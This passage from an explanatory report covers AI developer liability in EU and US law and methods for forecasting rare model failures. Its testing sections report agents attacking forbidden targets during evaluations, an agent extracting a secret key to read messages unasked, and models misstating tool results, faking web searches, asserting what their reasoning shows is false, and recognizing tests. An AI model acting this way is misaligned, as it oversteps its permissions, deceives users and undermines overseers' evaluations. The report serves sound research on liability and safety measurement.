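Member states generally may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's, but they have some freedom over the development-risk defense. A state whose law already holds manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects can keep that law if it notifies the Commission by December 9, 2026. Any state can also remove the defense for specific categories of products, which could include AI models, if this is proportionate and serves the public interest. The state must notify the Commission first and may have to wait six months.

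Finland is keeping its longstanding exclusion of the defense, and Hungary restricts it for medicines. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) listed nine states that had opted to keep the defense, among them Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Germany, however, denies it to manufacturers of products containing genetically modified organisms. Wagner explains that liability is stricter in this field because the risks of genetic engineering are especially hard to foresee. The same reasoning could apply to AI. Wagner nevertheless opposes extending the exception to other fields, because such a rule could be justified only if it applied to every manufacturer, and the Directive does not let Germany introduce one that broad.

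Many states will miss the deadline for putting the Directive into national law, which is also December 9. By late summer, Reed Smith counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with drafts in twelve other states. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee of the Swedish parliament backed a law that would start on January 1, 2027. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4. Until a state acts, an injured person has to rely on its existing law, because people normally can't sue a company directly under a directive. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive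 as far as they can.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover claims based on fault. According to Wagner, it would have added rights to evidence and linked presumptions of causation to national tort law. This would have helped people who suffered harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as privacy violations or reputational damage. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Wagner approves of the withdrawal and considers national tort law the right instrument for such harms.

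The argument revived in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate that October, in which Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law and a leading center-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the law to cover the testing and development of AI. The product liability rules have a gap here, because they exempt a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. If an unreleased model does damage during a test in California, a European victim may have to rely on fault-based law.

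### Can an opaque model meet the defense?

Manufacturers have rarely succeeded with the development-risk defense. Wagner knows of no successful case in 40 years of German practice, and the industry federation BusinessEurope acknowledged in 2006 that companies seldom used the defense and won with it even less often. But this record does not show how courts would decide AI cases, because a manufacturer with a good argument about the limits of knowledge may win without the defense. As Wagner points out, a product is not defective merely because it lacks a safety technology that did not yet exist.

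A developer could argue that opaque models are the kind of product the defense is meant for. Legislators extended liability to software and kept the defense without an exception for AI. On this argument, if no available evaluation or interpretability method could have found a dangerous tendency in the model's billions of parameters, the defect was undiscoverable. Knowing that models sometimes misbehave would not have helped, just as knowing that drugs can have side effects does not reveal the side effects of a new one.

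The opposing argument starts from a recital on defectiveness, under which a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" stays responsible for any resulting harm. On this view, the defect is the design that permits dangerous surprises, and developers already know about it. German case law offers some support, since the Federal Court of Justice does not allow the defense for manufacturing defects, even though quality controls cannot catch every faulty item. Similarly, a developer might know that a kind of failure occurs without being able to find each instance.

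A developer can also discover a failure by watching what an opaque model does, even without being able to explain the cause. Running the hypothetical agent through 100 million realistic simulated tasks would almost certainly expose its rare failures. The Hand formula might not require such expensive testing, but the wording of the defense contains no exception for cost.

The recital probably does not rule out the defense for every opaque model. It explains how to judge whether a product is defective, whereas the defense applies to products that are defective, and a recital can't override an article of the Directive. But the developer must prove the defense, and would have little chance if researchers had already documented the same kind of failure in similar models. It would have a better case if the failure was of a new kind and arose only in conditions nobody knew how to reproduce in a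 test.

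## Does a model's opacity excuse its developer?

Under the unpredictability defense, a developer argues that it is not liable because nobody could have predicted what its model did. The argument has serious academic support, although the scholars who developed it mostly see it as a failure of the law that needs fixing. In Europe, a developer that claims a defect was undiscoverable has to prove it. A developer sued for negligence in the United States needs no special defense, because the plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable.

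### The argument for an excuse

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argued that the legal test of proximate cause fails when an AI system is a black box, one whose way of reaching decisions nobody can tell. An expert can roughly rank the inputs to a weak black box by importance, but cannot do even this for a strong one. A large neural network spreads each decision over thousands of artificial neurons, and it may rely on patterns that no person could see. Bathaee reasoned that if the system's own creator cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either. In an early example from finance, trading algorithms reacted to one another and caused sudden crashes on a scale that hardly anyone could have predicted.

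*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) reaches a similar result by considering precautions, though it concerns people who use AI, such as doctors, rather than the companies that build it. Suppose a diagnostic system tells a doctor that her patient has a rare disease she hadn't suspected. The system is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so her own judgment is not a reliable check on it. She may be wrong whether she follows the advice or rejects it, and taking more care would not help her decide. If the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, using it was probably reasonable, though a plaintiff could argue that she should never have used it. Holding her responsible for an error that no human could detect would then amount to strict liability.

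A hypothetical by the law professor Ryan Calo, which Selbst discusses, shows how a developer might use both arguments. A company builds a self-driving hybrid car that tries different ways to save fuel. One car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the carbon monoxide kills the whole household. The designers knew the car might crash or run out of gas. They say it never occurred to them that it might poison anyone, and that they could not have guarded against a danger they had not imagined.

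### Foreseeing an error without explaining it

Selbst conceded that existing doctrine would probably treat most AI errors as foreseeable. If a medical system gives a wrong diagnosis, the patient suffers a familiar kind of harm. Knowing that the system sometimes errs may be enough to make that harm foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. Selbst still considered these errors unforeseeable for practical purposes, because the only alternative seemed to be strict liability for every mistake.

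Whether a surprising action falls within a system's task matters more than how strange it is. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its moves was so odd that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. Selbst pointed out that avoiding defeat by calling in a bomb threat would have been a very different surprise. In 2020, when the AI products on the market had narrow purposes, Selbst considered only the first kind of surprise realistic. Today's agents can browse the web and send messages, so the second kind is now plausible.

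Selbst suggested that more harms may count as foreseeable once people know a system could do almost anything, so broader abilities do not necessarily help the developer. According to Ramakrishnan, California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols against models acting on their own to do things that would be crimes if a person did them. In California, these include cyberattacks, extortion and theft. Both laws concern very large-scale harm, but a company that has written a protocol against theft by its own model can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility.

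Courts also don't need to understand a thing completely before they judge the people responsible for it. Drug companies often sell medicines without fully knowing how they work. Ramakrishnan compares AI cases to lawsuits against employers for careless supervision, in which courts consider evidence such as accident rates and the quality of employees' training, and don't need a neuroscientist to explain the employee's behavior. Similarly, a court could judge a developer by its testing, its release decisions and its model's accident record.

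Selbst's point about precautions is harder to answer, but it fits a doctor better than a developer. The doctor has little time to consider a single recommendation, while the developer had months to choose how to train and test the agent and which tools to let it use. Some precautions also work without anyone predicting a particular error. A company can prevent its agent from deleting files, or require a person to approve anything irreversible. In Calo's example, the designers had given the car the power to start its own engine, and everyone knows that exhaust fumes are deadly in a closed garage. A rule against running the engine there would have saved the family without the designers having to guess why the car might start it at night.

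Bathaee's own solution relies on precautions of this kind. When a system acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. The unpredictability defense is still largely persuasive when a developer has handled all three sensibly and the agent still does damage during an ordinary task.

### Is opacity a choice?

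Abungu argues that a model's opacity results from design choices and should not be treated as a fact of nature. Engineers usually define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave everything else out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water, beans and coffee, but not about where the beans come from. Abungu, who takes this example from other legal scholars, calls such decisions "abstraction choices". On this account, a company that builds its agent on a vast neural network has put accuracy ahead of being able to explain the results. If it trains the agent by reinforcement learning, it has also chosen not to specify what the agent should do in every situation. It should not then be able to cite the resulting unpredictability as an excuse when its agent injures people.

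The remedy is more modest than the argument. Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement only for personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, in lawsuits against their developers, and the proposal has three parts:

- Courts should leave the law alone where it already gives plaintiffs a fair chance. In Oregon, for example, judges in effect presume foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty.
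- Judges who decide duty by examining the detailed facts, as in New York, should adopt the categorical approach, which covers any injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, judges presume a duty but can set it aside for reasons of policy. They should do so only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.
- Juries should go on examining the detailed facts when they decide breach and proximate cause. A developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care.

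The proposal would therefore send more cases to a jury without specifying how the jury should decide them. Kentucky has already made a similar change for negligence cases generally. According to Abungu, its courts adopted a more categorical approach mainly because judges had been too ready to dismiss claims without a trial.

Critics of such changes argue that people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee, so making them liable for it will not prevent accidents. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that the prospect of more trials might encourage companies to build more transparent models. The second point assumes that companies are able to build such models.

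Whether developers can use an interpretable model depends on the task. Abungu lists simpler designs, such as decision trees and systems that follow written rules, but concedes that developers often reject them because they are less accurate or harder to scale. Interpretable models work well for some predictions. Selbst describes one that Rich Caruana and colleagues used to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. By inspecting what the model had learned, they discovered that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because people with asthma notice breathing problems early and hospitals treat them urgently. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent away some of the patients who most needed help. An opaque model would have learned the same pattern without anyone knowing to question it.

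Even in that study, interpretability helped because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Selbst observes that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, the doctors would not have known whether to believe the link.

No interpretable model can match a large neural network as a general-purpose agent. A decision tree, for example, cannot write software or answer a patient's email. Every leading developer uses large neural networks, which suggests that no practical substitute exists. That does not settle whether the choice is reasonable, because a whole industry can be careless, as Hand held in the tugboat case. But a jury would be unlikely to find a company careless merely for using a large neural network.

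But an alternative only has to be good enough for the job that went wrong. In the hospital example, conventional software could have scheduled the operations by written rules about urgency. If the agent's wider abilities added little to that job, the patient's family could reasonably ask why anyone gave it to a system nobody could explain. Depending on the answer, the hospital might be responsible rather than the developer, unless the developer had marketed its agent for scheduling operations.

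Treating opacity as a design choice is more useful for deciding who should bear the consequences of missing evidence. Abungu notes that American courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made it hard for the plaintiff to prove a claim. A developer that chose an opaque design and also failed to keep records of what its agent did would be a good candidate for this shift.

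### Can releasing a model be careless?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law cannot deal with unpredictable behavior. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures will come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". To decide whether a defendant was negligent, a court asks what precaution the defendant should have taken. If no reasonable precaution existed, the injured person gets nothing, however dangerous the activity was. Weil would therefore make developers strictly liable for such harm.

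The argument draws on economists' distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians in danger, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent if the driver drives carefully. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay for any accident on the way, which would give them a reason to consider whether the view was worth the risk. Weil sees releasing an advanced AI model as a similar decision, which negligence law does not examine.

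Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law can examine the decision to release a model, because releasing one despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball from a cricket ground hit a woman, and Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. By that reasoning, a club could be careless even if it could not predict which stroke would send a ball into the road.

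Both precedents help plaintiffs less than they first appear to. The woman in *Bolton* lost because players had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in 30 years. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an extreme case, whereas a general-purpose model may be useful to millions of people. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence lets courts consider such benefits. Someone injured by a rare failure of a widely useful model would therefore have trouble persuading a jury that the company should never have released it. It would be easier to argue that the company should have started with fewer users or kept the model away from certain tools.

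Weil's objection still holds for some accidents. Sometimes a model will be worth releasing, no further precaution will be worth taking, and somebody will get hurt anyway. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victim, as it did with the two paralyzed men in *Roe*.

Strict liability would compensate the people a model harms. Bathaee opposed it for black-box systems partly because a company that cannot foresee their effects cannot judge how much financial risk to accept. But a company can budget for accidents without foreseeing each one. Car insurers don't know which customers will crash next week, but they can set premiums because they know roughly how many will. A developer would need a reliable estimate of how often its model fails.

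Ramakrishnan also doubts that the unpredictability defense would impress a jury. A company would have to explain that it released a dangerous model despite having no way to reduce the risk of egregious behavior. That could invite punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan found no case of a developer answering a complaint about a model's misbehavior by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent. The companies instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

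This finding suggests that the defense would fail, but does not prove it. Lawsuits over general-purpose models are recent, and many allege that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person to commit suicide. A company would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen that harm. A developer might well try the argument if its agent failed in a way that was new to everyone in the field.

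### The behavioral malfunction rule

Even if unpredictability is no excuse, an injured person still has to prove that the developer was careless, which can be expensive. The developer has far more technical knowledge than the plaintiff, and expert witnesses may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many leading outside specialists used to work for AI companies. Some probably still own shares in them, and independent testing groups depend on the companies for access to their models.

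Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a behavioral malfunction rule. A plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way would have enough evidence of breach to reach a jury. The jury could, but would not have to, find the developer negligent without any evidence of how the developer had trained or tested the model. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the behavior caused the injury. Under a stronger version, the developer would lose on breach unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

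The rule extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. Barrels do not usually fall from windows unless somebody has been careless, so the man did not have to show what had gone wrong. Many states and the new European directive have a similar rule for products that obviously malfunction.

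Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction, and Ramakrishnan offers two definitions they could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions when it does something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as stealing. Under the second, it malfunctions when it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its users or others. Either would cover a chatbot that urges a teenager to commit suicide, or one that confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The hospital's agent is a less obvious case. Mistakenly moving a patient down a list is not a crime, so the family would have to show that people clearly expect a scheduling agent not to postpone urgent heart surgery without a medical reason.

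Opacity would matter much less under this rule, because the plaintiff would not have to explain the model's behavior. But the rule is fair only if malfunctions usually result from carelessness. Ramakrishnan thinks that egregious ones do. In such cases the developer has probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or released the model despite knowing about it.

The strength of this inference depends on how much care reduces malfunctions and on how many tasks careful and careless developers' models each handle. Suppose that models from careless developers malfunction once in every million tasks, and models from careful developers once in every 10 million. If the two groups handle the same number of tasks, the careless developers' models account for 10 of every 11 malfunctions, or about 91 percent. If careful developers' models handle 90 percent of the tasks, the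 careless share falls to about 53 percent, barely enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard of civil cases. With that same split of tasks, if care only halved the failure rate, the careless share would be about 18 percent, and most malfunctions would come from companies that had done nothing wrong.

The rule therefore works best for failures that developers know how to prevent, and it would be harsh on a careful company whose model failed in a way that nobody yet knew how to detect. As researchers learn to predict and prevent more kinds of failure, a malfunction becomes better evidence that the developer was careless.

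### What California's AB 316 bars

California has barred a closely related argument. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming or killing themselves, in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

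The law's ban is limited. The Civil Code still lets defendants present any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". They can also present evidence that other people or companies were partly at fault, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the ban without these exceptions when Krell introduced it that January. According to a Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025), amendments of September 2 clarified how the bill would affect certain defenses and evidence.

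If the hospital case arose in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing in its defense that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated this kind of failure, or that the hospital had entered the wrong data.

Courts may find it difficult to separate the argument California has banned from the evidence it allows. In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant can sometimes escape liability because a third person did something unforeseeable, such as committing a crime, that broke the chain of causation. A developer might say the same about its agent. If it treats the agent as an independent wrongdoer, it seems to be making the banned argument, but the statute expressly allows it to offer evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

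The reference to affirmative defenses is also a little odd. A defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defense, but in a negligence case the plaintiff usually has to prove that the harm was foreseeable. This part of the law only preserves what defendants may present, so it probably does not move that burden onto them.

The law firm Baker Botts reports that AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, and that some developers had previously tried to argue that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm. Ramakrishnan did not find the unpredictability defense in developers' answers, but this is compatible with Baker Botts's account, because a company can deny responsibility for what its agent did without claiming that the behavior was impossible to predict.

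### What a forecast would add

Developers already get little protection from a model's opacity, so they would lose little if its behavior became easier to predict. Better prediction would have a larger effect on the evidence about whether a developer was careless, and how careless it was.

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent that performs 100 million tasks a month knows only that it does serious damage somewhere between once in a million tasks and once in 10 million. At $50,000 an incident, the expected harm is between $6 million and $60 million a year. A safeguard that prevented every incident for $4 million a year would be worth its cost anywhere in that range, so the developer could not justify omitting it by citing uncertainty. If the safeguard cost $20 million a year, both sides could make a respectable argument. A sound forecast would do much to settle the dispute, since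 a rate of one in a million would favor the plaintiff and a rate of one in 10 million would favor the developer.

A forecast can also affect how much blame a company deserves. Punitive damages generally require proof that the defendant consciously disregarded a known and substantial risk. A plaintiff would have difficulty proving this by showing only that the company knew, as everyone does, that AI models sometimes misbehave. But at a rate of 1 in a million, the agent would cause about 1,200 serious incidents a year. If executives had read that figure and released the agent without the safeguard, the plaintiff would have a much stronger claim to punitive damages.

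## How well can testing forecast what a model will do?

The examples so far have assumed that the developer knows the agent's failure rate or could find it out. In practice, somebody has to estimate it, and the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Estimation methods have improved quickly since 2025, though they work better for chatbots than for agents.

A forecast can answer any of three questions about a harmful behavior:

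- Can it occur? If the agent wrecks one machine in a test, the answer is yes.
- How often will it occur? A rate such as 1 in 10 million tasks answers this.
- In which case will it occur? A developer that could tell which task was about to go wrong could stop that task and let the others run.

The answers have different legal uses. Proof that a behavior can occur makes it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. A rate supplies the P in the Hand formula. A prediction about a particular task would make precautions less burdensome, because people would have to check only the dangerous tasks. A test that answers one of these questions may not help answer the others.

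### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Testers can often show that a behavior is possible by setting up a situation likely to provoke it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest problems of the kind used in that evaluation and added an easier target that was forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never attacked it.

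Neither number estimates behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI deliberately chose extreme problems and ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the 55.4 percent shows what Sol could do but is weak evidence of how often it would do it. OpenAI also warned that a rate of zero on this test does not prove that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

Developers can avoid this distortion by testing ordinary tasks, but then they need an enormous number of them. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent runs it through 100,000 typical tasks before release. If the agent does serious damage in 1 of every 10 million tasks, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 1 percent:

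100,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01

The developer will almost certainly see no failures, but that proves little. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, says that after N independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ N. For 100,000 tasks, that limit is 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the agent's real failure rate.

At 100 million tasks a month, a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 3,000 incidents a month and a loss of $1.8 billion a year. The real expected loss is $6 million a year. A company could truthfully tell a jury that its agent had passed 100,000 tests in a row, but that result would be consistent with either loss. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 10 million, the company would need 30 million tasks without a failure.

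### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

An ordinary test records only whether each reply was acceptable. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it will produce a harmful reply. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 999 harmless replies and then a harmful one. Even if every reply in a test is harmless, some prompts will have had a higher chance of producing a harmful one than others. The pattern among the highest probabilities helps predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

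The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each test prompt, for example by sampling many replies to it.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

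The line in the third step has the equation

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants that the fit determines. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It shows that the upper ends of many different distributions take one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

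To illustrate the extrapolation with invented figures, suppose that the riskiest 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 3,000, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 400. A line through those two points predicts about 1 in 90 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts, and about 1 in 30 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. A developer that had tested only 1,000 prompts would learn that the public, sending many more, would probably find some that worked quite often.

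Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest probability that any one of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts would elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50. But the method underestimated the danger only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

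The riskiest prompt matters most if a single determined user could do great harm. The developer of the hypothetical agent would be more interested in the total risk, which is the chance that at least one of n prompts leads to a harmful reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even if p is tiny for every prompt. Forecasts of this risk for up to 500,000 prompts, based on a test of 1,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Such forecasts would be too imprecise to settle a close argument about whether a safeguard was worth its cost, but they could still reveal a danger that an ordinary test had missed.

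Going from 100,000 test tasks to the agent's 100 million a month would be a thousandfold extrapolation, about the largest that Jones and colleagues checked. But their checks used far smaller numbers and mostly short replies whose probability a computer can calculate directly. An agent's task may take hours, so repeating each one hundreds of times would be expensive.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of repetitions needed to estimate how often a prompt produces harmful replies. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produced such replies more often, then sampled from that version and corrected for the change. For example, if a particular harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This gives the rate for a prompt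 that the tester already has, so the tester still has to find the right prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to learn how a new model will behave with users is to have it continue conversations they had with earlier models. OpenAI began describing such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and has since compared forecasts from a later version of the method with what happened after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehavior and another model to count how often each known kind occurred. After release, they repeated the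 counts on real conversations with the new model.

In their main test, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. They registered a first set of forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The table gives five of the 20 forecasts, including some of the best and worst. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

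| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

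The rate for tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it predicted a slight fall in the rate of encouraging emotional dependence, which rose to about two and a half times its previous level. Its worst error was for the browser trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For the hypothetical agent, an error of that size would turn a true loss of $6 million a year into an estimate of $4 million or $9 million. An underestimate by a factor of 21 would put the loss at less than $300,000, making many worthwhile safeguards look too expensive.

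Replaying conversations was much better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The usual tests use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, and OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on prohibited content, such as hate and sexual material, counting only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as often as chance. A better score than last year's in a system card is therefore weak evidence that users will see less of the problem.

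For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed substantially, but a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a technical mismatch that OpenAI has since corrected, so later forecasts may be better.

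Developers can also use the method to discover that a behavior is possible. The browser trick first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI would have found it before release if it had been using the method then. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million tasks would probably not appear even in a simulation of a million conversations.

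### Long agent runs

An agent's past tasks are harder to replay than a chatbot's conversations because the agent acts on files, websites and other systems that have changed since then. The developer also can't run an untested model on the live systems, since it might cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

OpenAI addresses this by having a second model imitate the tools. If the agent asks to delete a file, the second model makes up a realistic response and no real file is deleted. Williams and colleagues checked the realism by asking another model to judge which of two runs was real and which was simulated. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. They then gave the imitator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood then, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised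 the figure to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if the judge could not tell the runs apart.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by simulating 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra took such actions in 34 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, while GPT-5.6 Sol took them in 73. In one of these tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

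A plaintiff's lawyer would want to see this kind of forecast because it gives a rate for specific harmful actions by an agent doing ordinary work. But the rate is based on only 34 cases, so by chance alone the true rate in such a simulation could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 1,100. OpenAI also says the results are more informative about use inside the company than about use by its customers, who set different tasks.

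None of the 54,218 tasks produced a case in the most serious category, where the action is part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

The risk of failure also grows with the length of a task. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious mistake at each step. If the steps were independent, a task of 10 steps would go wrong about once in 10,000 times, and a task of 500 steps about once in 200. Real steps are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions early may act on the mistake for hours. OpenAI's simulations have the new model redo only the last stretch of an older model's work, so they could miss a failure that begins with the new model's own early choices. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve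 their estimates.

### Predicting which task will fail

Developers can't tell from a failure rate which customer the next failure will affect. Researchers have made some progress on predicting individual cases, but mainly on predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales to measure the demands a task makes, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other people's beliefs. A question scores 0 on a scale if it makes no demand of that kind, and the hardest questions score 5 or more. The researchers used a language model to score 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and recorded which questions each of 15 models got right. They then trained a simple statistical program for each model to predict success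 from a question's scores.

The researchers paired a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, and measured how often the program had given the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The program averaged 84 percent for questions like those in the training data, 81 percent for new kinds of task and 75 percent for entirely new benchmarks. Its predicted probabilities were also accurate on average, so when it gave questions a 70 percent chance of success, the model got roughly 70 percent of them right.

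A developer could use such a program to refuse tasks that its model would probably get wrong, or to send them to a person. In Abungu's hospital example, it might flag a patient whose unusual combination of conditions made the scheduling decision difficult. But the most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is now two years old, and the benchmarks contained few tasks for agents. The method also predicts only mistakes that come from a lack of ability, so it might miss cases where an agent could do the task properly but deletes a backup to finish sooner.

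Individual cases are much harder to predict than overall scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted a new model's benchmark scores from a few known ones. With five known scores for GPT-4.1, the median error for the others was 3.3 percentage points. But a hospital that knew its agent would score 90 percent on a medical benchmark would still not know which patients' cases it would get wrong.

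No method can yet predict with much confidence which cases will lead to rare and serious harms. Suppose a warning system caught every one of the hypothetical agent's failures and gave a false alarm in only 1 of every 1,000 safe tasks. In a month it would flag 10 tasks that would fail and about 100,000 safe ones. The system might still be worthwhile if checking a task took a few seconds, but a flag would be a poor predictor of failure.

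### When a model recognizes a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Many models can tell the difference, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier runs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified at least 98.9 percent of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labeled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1 percent of replayed ones. A major advantage of replaying conversations is therefore that the model rarely identifies them as tests.

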